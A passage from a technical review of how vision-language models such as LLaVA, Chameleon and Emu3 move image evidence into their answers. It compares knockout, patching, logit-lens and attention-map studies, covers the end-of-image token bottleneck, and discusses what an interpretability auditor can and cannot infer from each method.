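Removing all image tokens from layer 14 onward changed LLaVA's accuracy on two spatial benchmarks by less than 0.2 points. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, the F1 score fell from 81.9 to 80.4. Access to the image tokens in those later layers therefore can't be very important for these short answers.

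*Through the LENS* (2026) comes to yet another conclusion, based on which image and text vectors lie close together. It describes progressive late fusion in LLaVA. The studies of this one family show how much the method matters:

| Source | Method | Layers that stand out in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Block the question from the image, nine layers at a time | 0 to 4, then near 10 |
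| Palacios and colleagues | Skip image processing and block reading, five layers at a time | near 8 |
| *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* | Swap the image tokens, keep the text | 8, 10 and 11 |
| Song and colleagues | Zero the image tokens at one layer | shallow layers, then near 29 |
| *Through the LENS* | Compare the positions of vectors | late layers |

The model matters too, though less. With the same swapping method, nearly all of the image's effect has reached the text by layer 14 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B. *Through the LENS* reports early fusion in Qwen3-VL, followed by partial separation and late recombination. Vectors can evidently become similar at a different depth from the one where the decisive information moves.

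In Qwen3.5-4B, two layers contribute 71% of the effect, and both are among the quarter of its layers that use full attention. Ordinary knockout would reach them but could miss part of the remaining 29%. PaliGemma, a projection model from Google, may be a real outlier. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that attention between image and text is negligible in PaliGemma's early layers and significant only in the last few. That finding comes from attention weights, so swapping the image at each layer would be a useful check.

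The task seems to affect the route more than the depth at which text reads the image. Zhang and colleagues saw drops in the same layers for all six types of question. In the traffic-light experiment, questions about safety and questions about the detail reached the last position within two layers of each other. But when the last position reads the image directly, the image tokens can keep their influence until late in the network. The disagreement over early and middle layers in LLaVA thus comes mostly from differences in method, and less from the model and the task.

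### Longer answers return to the image

A model that writes out its reasoning may need to read the image again. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B counting questions about photographs and synthetic scenes. Blocking the answer's access to the image lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step, but made no difference when it answered immediately, as long as the question's tokens had been able to read the image.

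On the synthetic scenes, blocking the image after 32 generated tokens still caused about two-thirds of the loss from blocking it at the start. Blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss. Stating the objects' colours in the prompt removed the loss, while a description without the colours did not. The model apparently needs the image until the relevant facts are in the text. On the photographs, step-by-step reasoning didn't make the model more accurate, but it did make the model more dependent on continued access to the image.

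*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* found something similar in Qwen3.5-4B. Removing the image tokens from layer 16 on did not reduce accuracy on short answers, but it lowered it by 18 points when the model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. Keeping the image tokens readable but no longer updating them recovered 97% of the loss. So a route that seems unnecessary in a test with one-word answers can still be necessary for longer ones.

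### What should an auditor check?

An auditor who checks only what the last position reads from the image can miss most of the evidence. In the traffic-light experiment, that check would have missed nearly all of the picture's effect, even though only the picture differed between the two runs. A monitor that records the last position's attention to the image has the same limitation.

It's better to start by changing the image and confirming that the answer changes. In the banana example, the auditor can then copy the text vectors from the green run into the yellow run in every layer, leaving the yellow banana's image tokens in place. If the model answers "green", the evidence normally travels through the text vectors. If it answers "yellow", the last position probably gets the evidence directly from the image tokens. The auditor should then block each route alone, followed by both together.

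These tests need to include the chat template's formatting tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* left them out. Blocking the last position from attending to the question's tokens lowered the score by only 1.5 points on natural images for questions about where two objects are relative to each other, even though the conflicting-evidence test had shown that the model answers such questions mainly through the text. The paper suggests that the information may have passed through the formatting tokens, or that the model fell back on reading the image directly.

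## Where does image evidence travel in early-fusion models?

In the early-fusion models Chameleon and Emu3, much of the image evidence that reaches the text goes through a single formatting token, the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues discovered this and call the token a "narrow gate". They posted their first results in December 2024 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

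They compared these two models with four that started from pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U-7B. The tasks came from four datasets. VQAv2 has questions about photographs, MS-COCO and Flickr30k have captioned photographs, and ImageNet has photographs labelled by class. From ImageNet, they used only the photographs of animals.

Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and understanding images. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the generation version on 187,500 examples so that one model could do both. Their Emu3 results therefore describe this fine-tuned model rather than either released version.

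### Which positions hold the evidence?

The researchers first measured where the text's attention goes. They gave each model 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by "This animal is a". They added up the attention that each position, up to and including the end-of-image token, received from the text, and expressed each sum as a share of the total.

They also measured how much information about the animal the vector at a position contains. For each photograph, they found the 30 others with the most similar vectors at the same position and layer, and calculated the fraction that showed the same kind of animal. If 12 of those 30 show flamingos, a flamingo photograph scores 0.4. With 100 kinds of animal in equal numbers, a vector with no information about the animal would score about 0.01.

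| Position | Share of the text's attention | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, end-of-image token | 40–50% in layers 2 to 6, at least 15–20% in the second half | above 0.4 |
| Chameleon-7B, last image token | 66–86% in the middle and final layers | near 0 |
| Emu3, end-of-image token | at least 30–40% after layer 10 | above 0.25 |
| Emu3, tokens giving the image's size | 10–40% before layer 17 and after layer 30 | near 0 |
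| LLaVA, end-of-image token | 10–20% up to layer 13, then less than 10% | about 0.2, later below 0.1 |
| LLaVA, image tokens | nearly all the rest | above 0.4 |

In Chameleon-7B, the last image token attracts most of the attention in the later layers but contains almost no information about the animal. The 32nd image token also attracts heavy attention, in layers 5 to 10, and has a score near zero. An auditor who ranked positions by attention would put the last image token first and would probably be misled.

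The other image tokens in Chameleon and Emu3 contain class information in the early layers but gradually lose it after layer 10. From then on, the end-of-image token contains the most class information. A repeat of the measurement with MS-COCO compared the vectors with those of written captions instead of class labels and gave much the same result.

A token can have a high class score even if the model doesn't use the class information in it. In Janus, the end-of-image token contains plenty of class information from the earliest layers, but blocking the text from attending to it changes none of the scores by more than 0.01.

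### What happens when the text can't attend to the token?

Serra and colleagues ran two attention knockouts on 2,000 examples from each dataset. One stopped the text from attending to the end-of-image token, and the other stopped it from attending to the image tokens. Each left the other route open, so neither blocked every path from the image to the text.

The VQAv2 column gives accuracy. The two caption columns give CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and the ImageNet column gives the class score of the output vectors.

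| Model | Text can't attend to | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (intact) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | (intact) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
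| LLaVA | (intact) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking a single token lowers performance more on every task than blocking all the image tokens. Chameleon-34B depends on that token just as much for captions. Blocking it lowers the model's scores from 0.47 to 0.01 on MS-COCO and from 0.41 to 0.01 on Flickr30k. On VQAv2, its score falls from 0.59 to 0.39.

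The results for Emu3 are less clear. On the caption and animal tasks, blocking the end-of-image token does more damage than blocking the image tokens, as in Chameleon. On VQAv2, however, blocking the image tokens lowers the score by 0.15, while blocking the end-of-image token lowers it by only 0.09, or 16%. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the image tokens does less damage in both models, and that Emu3 loses roughly half its performance across tasks when the end-of-image token is blocked, but neither statement fits Emu3's VQAv2 results.

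One possible reason is that VQAv2 questions are often about details. A single vector might hold the gist of a picture, which is enough for a caption, while details such as the number or colour of bananas pass to the text directly from the image tokens. Kaduri and colleagues found a similar division in a projection model, whose prompt tokens held the type of scene but apparently not the colours. For Emu3 this is only a guess, and sorting its VQAv2 errors by question type would be an easy check.

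Chameleon-7B also scores lower when the text can't attend to the image tokens, so some evidence may take the direct route, but most of the loss comes from one token. Blocking only the last image token lowers VQAv2 to 0.42, MS-COCO to 0.32 and Flickr30k to 0.20, which is 76% to 82% of the loss from blocking all the image tokens. This token receives heavy attention but holds hardly any class information, so blocking it may disturb the computation rather than remove evidence. In Chameleon-34B, the same knockout lowers scores by at most 0.02. The direct route may therefore carry even less evidence in Chameleon-7B than the fall from 0.51 to 0.40 suggests.

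### Replacing the token

The end-of-image token also marks the change from image to text, so a model might need it to answer at all, regardless of what the token encodes about the picture. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing the token's vector with a normal end-of-image vector from another picture.

Serra and colleagues arranged 20 animals in ten pairs, such as hippopotamus and jaguar, with 100 photographs of each animal. They patched the end-of-image vector from a run on one animal into a run on the other, for example from a jaguar photograph into a hippopotamus photograph, one layer at a time. They then checked which of the two animals the model gave the higher probability after "This animal is a".

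At the best layers, the patch switched the predicted class in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no effect in LLaVA. In Chameleon and Emu3, the patch changed more than the relative probability of two words, since the patched probabilities came close to those of the run that supplied the vector. The overlap reached 0.86 for Chameleon and 0.70 for Emu3, where 1 means identical.

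This is better evidence than the knockouts, because every image token still comes from the hippopotamus image. The two routes carry conflicting evidence, and Chameleon's answer usually follows the end-of-image token. In the conflicting-evidence test of *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, which used a very similar task, Qwen3-VL-4B instead followed the image tokens when it named objects, but that test did not patch special tokens.

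The patch starts to work about 30% of the way through the network. After an earlier patch, the token can probably still collect information about the hippopotamus from the image tokens in later layers, which would dilute the information about the jaguar.

These results all concern the identity of an animal that usually fills much of the photograph. To test whether information about a banana's colour takes the same route, an auditor would have to patch between two photographs that differ only in that colour.

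### Can LLaVA's score of zero be right?

When the text can't attend to the image tokens, LLaVA scores 0.00 on VQAv2, which is too low to be explained by the loss of the image alone. A related model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, scores about 40% on the same benchmark without images. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 51.4% without images and 68.9% with them. Those 960 items are multiple-choice, so guessing helps more, but 51.4% is still far above zero.

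The same knockout also drops Janus to 0.00, but it leaves Pixtral at 0.37 and VILA-U at 0.39, about what the models might score from the questions alone. The knockout probably removes the image evidence in all four models and, in LLaVA and Janus, also breaks something needed for answering.

This could happen in at least two ways. The model might reply that it can't see an image, much as InternVL2-76B did in one of the knockouts by Kaduri and colleagues. That reply is sensible but scores zero on VQAv2. The cause could also be numerical. Serra and colleagues describe setting the attention weights to zero, and if the remaining weights aren't rescaled, those of a position that normally gives 70% of its attention to the image add up to much less than they did in training. Reading a sample of LLaVA's answers would probably show which explanation is right.

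The caption scores can't distinguish a working model that has no image evidence from a broken one. A caption written without the picture would match the human captions only by luck, so both models would score close to zero.

The contrast between LLaVA and Chameleon still holds despite this problem, because it doesn't depend on the 0.00. LLaVA's VQAv2 and caption scores barely change when the text can't attend to the end-of-image token, and patching that token doesn't change its answers. But the 0.00 shouldn't count as a measure of how much evidence LLaVA takes from its image tokens. Pixtral's fall from 0.79 to 0.37 is a more believable estimate for a model of this kind.

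Chameleon-7B's 0.25 on VQAv2 could also lie below its no-image score. The tables don't include no-image scores for any of the models, though they would be easy to measure. Another useful control would be to replace the image tokens with those from an unrelated photograph instead of blocking them, so that the text tokens would still have normal image tokens to attend to.

### Why does the bottleneck form?

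Serra and colleagues suggest that three causes act together: training from scratch on images and text, training the model to generate images as well as text, and using low-level image codes. These codes come from a tokenizer that learns to reconstruct pixels, so they describe local features such as texture more than the content of the scene. The model's connections can't be the cause, because LLaVA has the same ones.

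The proposed link is that these conditions keep image and text apart inside the network. In 10,000 pairs of photographs and captions, the median cosine similarity between image and text vectors (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for the same direction) stayed below 0.10 in every layer of Chameleon. Across layers, it fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3 and rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA. If image vectors stay this different from text vectors, it makes some sense for one position to collect the image's content in a form the text can use.

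The six models allow only a partial test of the three causes:

| Model | Trained from scratch | Low-level image codes | Generates images | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Emu3 | yes | yes | yes | yes, except on VQAv2 |
| Janus | no | no | yes | no |
| VILA-U | no | no | yes | no |
| LLaVA | no | no | no | no |
| Pixtral | no | no | no | no |

Janus and VILA-U both generate images without showing the bottleneck, so generating images isn't enough to produce it. Discrete image codes aren't enough either, since VILA-U uses them, though it builds them from features that a text-aligned encoder has already given some meaning. Janus reads images through a text-aligned encoder and generates them through a separate path.

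The first two columns are identical, so these models can't show whether training from scratch or low-level codes matters more, or whether both are necessary. They also can't show whether generating images contributes anything, because every model with the other two properties also generates images.

Testing a recent model could separate two of the causes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends a pretrained text model, Apertus 1.0, with low-level image codes from a tokenizer trained only to reconstruct pixels. The model takes these codes as input and also learns to predict them, and an end marker closes each image. If patching that marker changes the model's answer, a bottleneck doesn't require training from scratch; if the patch has no effect, low-level codes and image prediction aren't enough to produce one. Nobody seems to have published this test yet.

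Serra and colleagues also didn't test the reverse case, early-fusion models with continuous image features, and they list this as a limitation. Several 2026 models, such as Qwen3.5, combine early multimodal training with an image encoder, so the gap concerns models that people use.

### Training the bottleneck away

Serra and colleagues also fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 while preventing the text from attending to the end-of-image token. They made one pass through 15,000 examples, half from VQAv2, in batches of 128, which is about 117 updates. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

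At the start, both models did much worse with the token blocked, especially at captions. By the end, they did nearly as well with it blocked as with it readable. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did not narrow the gap, so the improvement came from the masking rather than the extra training. Performance with all tokens readable stayed roughly constant.

Apart from the mask, the connections are the same before and after this training. The models therefore learned the bottleneck, and a short round of further training was enough for them to learn another route. An auditor who monitors the end-of-image token would have to repeat the knockout and patching tests after every model update, even if the architecture hasn't changed.

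It is less certain that the fine-tuned models stopped using the token. The knockout shows that they can work without it, but the token was never readable during the masked training, so the models might use it again once it is readable. Patching the token in the fine-tuned models would settle this. Measuring the similarity of image and text vectors again would also help. If the vectors remain far apart while the text tokens successfully read the image tokens, their separation can't be what forces the evidence through one position.

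### Does the result hold in later studies?

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) come closest to a replication in *Believing Is Seeing*. They tested eleven models, including Emu3-Chat, the released version of Emu3 for understanding images. They paired each question with two photographs of similar scenes, the first consistent with the model's prior and the second contradicting it. They then copied vectors from the run on the first photograph into the run on the second, one band of layers at a time, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two answers, as a share of the difference between the runs.

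| Model | Band starts at | Image positions | Other prompt positions | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 50% of depth | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| | 75% | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| | 88% | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| | 75% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| | 88% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

In the last eighth of Emu3-Chat's layers, patching the image positions still reproduces about half of the effect. In the other models mapped this way, it reproduces 0.20 of the effect or less at that depth. Emu3-Chat evidently keeps reading from the image positions until very late.

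Whether these results fit a strong bottleneck depends on how the end-of-image token was classified. If it was counted among the image positions, the late reading could be the text drawing on that one token, as in the earlier experiments. If it was counted among the other prompt positions, it was included when they were all patched together, which never reproduced more than 22% of the effect. That would be hard to reconcile with a strong bottleneck on these questions. Patching the token separately would distinguish the two cases.

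Vankadaru and DuTell also tested Fuyu-8B, which has no image encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model. In this model, the other prompt positions reproduced at most 4% of the effect, and the image positions still reproduced 81% of it in the band of layers that starts three-quarters of the way through the model. So in a model without an encoder, the evidence can also stay at the image positions for most of the network and then reach the answer mostly without passing through the question.

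A different comparison suggests that the timing varies with the design. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three projection models with three they call "native" (EVE, SOLO and SAIL), a label they don't limit to models trained from scratch. They added random noise to the internal vectors and measured how far scores fell on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Noise in layers 0 to 7 lowered the "native" models' scores by 20.6 to 24.1 points and the projection models' by 8.9 to 13.4. Noise in layers 16 to 32 affected the projection models more, lowering their scores by 17.9 to 19.8 points, compared with 10.9 to 13.7 for the "native" models.

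This makes sense if the early layers of the "native" models do work that a separate encoder does in LLaVA. But noise disturbs text as well as image vectors, and Zhu and Wu didn't test the end-of-image token, so their result can't confirm or refute the bottleneck.

Emu3's successor would be a natural model to test next. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model with 34 billion parameters, up from Emu3's 8 billion, and apparently no one has published a knockout or patching test of its end-of-image token. Greater size alone probably wouldn't remove a bottleneck, since Chameleon's captions depended on the token at least as much at 34 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

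## Do attention maps and image tokens show which part of the picture was used?

It is easier to find the layer where image evidence enters the text than the part of the picture it came from. Layers run in a fixed order, so an auditor can block or replace information at one layer and know which layers come after it. But patches exchange information in all 24 layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder and again inside the language model, so information about a banana may reach the text through the token for a patch of tablecloth.

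"The answer came from there" can therefore mean that the answer would change if that part of the photograph changed, which an auditor can test by editing the pixels. It can also mean that the vectors at the matching token positions carried the evidence. Most of the tools below test the second claim, which supports the first only if each token still carries information mainly from its own patch.

### Removing the tokens that cover an object

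Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that attention maps and image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly show which part of the picture was used. They chose photographs in which one object filled about 2–4% of the picture, and kept the 4,318 in which the model identified the object but failed to once noise covered it. The object's pixels were therefore necessary in every case, and the remaining question was where the information from those pixels was after the encoder.

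To find out, they replaced some of the 576 image tokens at the language model's input with an average image token. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong. "Highest-ranked" tokens are those a gradient-based method rated most important, and "outsized" tokens have unusually large vectors.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
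| Object's own (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object's own and immediate neighbours (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest-ranked (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsized (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing only the object's own tokens causes less than half the loss caused by replacing the neighbouring tokens as well. The encoder apparently spreads information about an object a short distance beyond the object's own tokens. An auditor who replaces only the tokens directly over the banana would underestimate how much the banana matters.

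Neo and colleagues also blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in every layer. The model still correctly answered 67% of the open questions it had previously got right, compared with 13% when they replaced the same tokens at the input. Much of the evidence about the object must therefore reach the answer through other positions, and a map of the last position's attention would miss that part.

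Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the test to drawing a box around an object. They used 2,248 objects that the models could identify in the original photograph but not after an editing tool had removed them. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | InternVL-3.5-8B, box |
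|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| All that touch the object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| The same, without the outermost ring | 55.3 | 31.7 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| At least as many, at random | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |

Removing the object's interior tokens makes little difference as long as its outermost tokens remain. The evidence is concentrated in one region but redundant within it, so someone testing tokens one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

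InternVL-3.5 has another kind of redundancy because it receives each picture twice, as a thumbnail and as enlarged tiles. Removing the object from the thumbnail alone lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, removing it from the tiles alone by 6.6, and removing it from both by 50.1. An auditor who removed the object from only one copy would conclude that it hardly mattered.

The same study shows that a token's content depends only loosely on its place in the sequence. Shuffling all the image tokens ruined the boxes but barely affected naming, which improved in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 58.1% to 62.4%. Shuffling only the tokens within the object left LLaVA's boxes almost unchanged but reduced InternVL's box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the object's tokens act as a container whose internal arrangement is largely irrelevant, which describes LLaVA well but not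 InternVL.

### Why did another study find the opposite?

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, report that tokens with a strong causal effect often lie outside the target. They worked inside the vision encoder, starting with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They corrupted the whole image, restored one internal vector at a time from the intact run, and measured how much of the lost score came back:

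Γ = (score after restoring − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score)

If the intact score is 0.30, the corrupted score 0.10 and the score after restoring one vector 0.15, then Γ is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The correlation between Γ and the overlap of the token's patch with a box around the target was 0.062 over 100 examples. In six larger models, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because both groups tested LLaVA-1.5, where the correlation was about 0.05. The type of corruption doesn't explain it either. Kumar S and colleagues used both blur and diffusion noise, and all the correlations stayed close to zero, although individual results changed, such as from 0.09 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5. The task might contribute, since matching a description can involve more of the picture than naming an object. But object tokens mattered at least as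 much for drawing boxes as for naming, so a task that requires a location doesn't necessarily use evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

The design of the intervention is a better explanation. Neo's group removed a whole set of tokens after the encoder had finished, which tests whether those tokens are necessary. Restoring one vector inside the encoder tests whether that vector is enough while everything around it is still corrupted. If an object's information is spread over a dozen tokens, restoring one of them may have little effect. A background token that has gathered information from the whole picture may have a much larger effect when restored, because later encoder layers can pass its content to every patch. Vision encoders are known to have such tokens, called register tokens, which tend to have unusually large vectors. Replacing them at the language model's input did little harm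 in LLaVA, but they could still matter earlier, inside the encoder. Checking whether the causal tokens in *Where To Look?* have unusually large vectors would test this.

The study's overlap measure may also exaggerate the mismatch. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The study presents a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as an example of a mismatch, but its patch could lie entirely inside the target box.

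The correlation can also be low when there is a real tendency. For example, an image might have 100 tokens, 10 of them inside the target. If one token inside the target and three outside it have a strong effect, a token inside is three times as likely to have a strong effect as one outside, but the correlation is only 0.10.

Another result in the study fits this reading. It is the overlap between two lists of tokens, apparently the ten with the largest effect and the ten that best match the target. For LLaVA-1.5, about two tokens appear on both lists. If the lists come from its 576 image tokens, chance would produce an overlap of 0.17 tokens on average (10 × 10 / 576). For InternVL-2, the overlap is below 0.1, so the tendency may not be general.

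The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The tokens around an object are necessary for identifying it in LLaVA, while individual tokens elsewhere can also have a strong effect inside the encoder. To compare the two findings directly, one could corrupt the image and restore all the object's tokens together, then restore equally large groups of tokens elsewhere, running the test both in the encoder and at the language model's input.

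### Can an auditor read an image token?

If image tokens could be translated into words, an auditor could look for the ones that mean "green". The logit lens attempts this translation by taking a token's vector from some layer, treating it as if it came from the last layer, and looking up which word it would predict. Neo and colleagues applied it to 170 photographs of fairly large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, it gave the object's name for an average of 23.7% of the tokens covering the object in LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B.

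These words appear late, on average at layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA. In the image-swapping experiments on the same model, layers 8, 10 and 11 contributed most of the picture's effect on the answer. Many image tokens may therefore become readable only after the information used in the answer has passed from them to the text tokens.

The logit lens is also biased towards the next word, because that is what the last layer predicts. For example, when a picture contained the written word "couch", the lens could produce "potato".

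Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compare image tokens with words in context instead. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model and stored the vectors of the words at eight depths. For each image token, they retrieved the five most similar vectors and asked GPT-5 whether any of the five words fitted the picture. The averages cover 15 projection models and all the layers tested:

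| Method | Compares an image token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | words in context, from several layers | 68% |
| EmbeddingLens | the vocabulary's input vectors | 32% |
| Logit lens | the vocabulary's output vectors | 24% |

The 24% and Neo's 23.7% are close only by coincidence. Neo's group required the object's name, whereas GPT-5 accepted any word for something visible in the region, conceptually related to it, or present elsewhere in the image. The last category is a problem for identifying a region, because a tablecloth token that matched "banana" would count as interpretable if there were a banana elsewhere. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with human ones, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

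A low score can be due to the lens as much as to the model. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores of three models to a few text vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling the vectors removed these false matches and raised the three models' scores to roughly 50–80% in all layers.

Even a correct translation doesn't show that the model used the token. In a photograph of apples, the logit lens decoded some background tokens as numbers that seemed to refer to the count. When Neo's group replaced those tokens, the description stayed the same, and the numbers still appeared. LatentLens doesn't yet include such a test, and lists the effect on the model's behaviour as unstudied. An auditor who finds "green" in the banana's tokens should still replace them and check whether the answer changes.

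### Tracing features from the image to a word

Transcoder tracing tries to connect what the tokens contain with what the model outputs. A transcoder is a substitute for the feed-forward component of a layer. It converts the incoming vector into a long list of features, keeps the few dozen most active ones, and adds up one output vector for each. One feature might respond to pictures of Mars, for example. Researchers can then calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one:

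contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B, a projection model. The resulting graph links image tokens and words, through the active features, to the candidates for the next word. Because the calculation keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, the graph can show what passed along an attention connection but not why the model attended to a particular image patch.

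To check a graph, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated features found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but it is limited because the experiments ran on the model with transcoders in place of its own components, and the researchers judged the changes by inspection rather than with a score.

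The method also has trouble tracing features back to parts of the picture. Gemma's encoder pools 4,096 patches into 256 tokens, and the language model then mixes them further. Yang and colleagues relied on the encoder's attention maps to show which region a feature responds to, but the maps sometimes failed to highlight the relevant part.

In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues tested the link to regions more directly in the same model (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*). They scored every image patch by its contribution to a word in a caption, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. The word's probability fell further than when they chose patches with sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reproduces a layer's vectors rather than its computation. A comparison with random patches, or with patches covering the named object, would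 have been more informative.

Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Removing the ten highest-scoring patches then changed almost nothing, but removing any ten patches should leave the answer "Paris" unchanged. The result is therefore weak support for their view that the method doesn't find visual evidence where none was used. The graphs support that view better, since they contained very few connections from the image to the answer. The control does show that removing ten patches isn't disruptive in itself, so the falls in the caption test probably came from lost evidence.

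The tracing is not yet precise enough to judge individual answers. On 150 examples, a classifier based on five properties of the graphs separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUC of 0.68. Given one random answer of each kind, it would rate the hallucinated one as more likely to be hallucinated 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features are also hard to label. Of the 40,960 in a layer, only four responded to a single word, and about half responded to between 21 and 100 words.

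### The question can change what an image token contains

An interpretation of the image tokens may hold for only one question. If the question comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to it. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B pictures of coloured shapes after questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" In the middle and late layers, a simple classifier could predict from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object. Without a question in the prompt, the classifier did no better than chance.

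The researchers turned this difference into a vector that they could add to any object's tokens. In one picture with a single green shape, they added it to the tokens of a blue cross and asked how many green shapes there were. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the picture had not changed. For Qwen2.5-VL, such interventions worked about 60% of the time on counting questions and almost always on yes/no and spatial questions. Vectors from the simple shapes also worked on photographs.

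So an object's tokens can contain information from the question as well as evidence from the picture, and patching them into a run with a different question transfers both.

Later layers also strengthened whichever attribute the question was about. When Song, Lepori and Pavlick stopped the relevant object's tokens from changing any further, the model's preference for the right answer weakened, even when they did this only in the last layers. A lens applied under the prompt "Describe the image" may therefore show different information from what the model uses to answer "Is the banana ripe?" This difference does not arise in these models when the question follows the image.

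### Are attention weights a record of use?

An attention map shows how much weight a position gives to each image token, usually as a heat map over the picture. It's easy to produce and understand, and some of what it shows is real.

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked four projection models to name the fruit in a photograph and then solve an unrelated maths puzzle, in a fixed form of words. Attention to the image peaked when the models produced the fruit's name. The researchers then blocked the image at different moments:

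| Image blocked | Fruit correct, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Fruit correct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| During "The fruit in the image is" | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| At the fruit's name, for the current position only | 33.4% | 46.7% |
| At the fruit's name, for all positions after the image | 15.0% | 28.5% |

The peak matters, since blocking the image there causes a large loss and blocking it just before causes none. With the image fully blocked at the fruit's name, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" in 579 of 927 cases, although only 72 of the photographs showed bananas. It was still right about 50 of those 72, even though it could not use the image when naming the fruit.

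Other high attention weights were unimportant. In some of the models, the first token of the prompt received around 30% of the attention. Blocking it throughout raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%. Attention to the image also stayed high for one step after the model had produced the fruit's name. In Chameleon, the last image token attracts most of the attention in later layers but holds almost no information about the animal. An attention peak is a good place to run a blocking test, but the test is still needed to check whether the model relies on what it attends to there.

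Gupta and colleagues added up the attention to the whole image, so their results show when the models use the image but not which part they use. Evidence about regions comes mostly from failures. The clearest case is in *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), which reports that deep layers focus on the region containing the evidence even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that region for the model improved its answers without further training, so at least some of these errors occurred because the model didn't use evidence that was available to it.

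*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In pictures of altered objects, such as three-legged animals, the last layer's attention fell on the altered detail, but models still tended to answer from memory. The attention map is weak evidence of how the answer arose, because short answers in projection models depend little on what the last position reads from the image in the final layers. Even so, a correct-looking map with a wrong answer is enough to show that such a map can't prove that the answer was based on the image.

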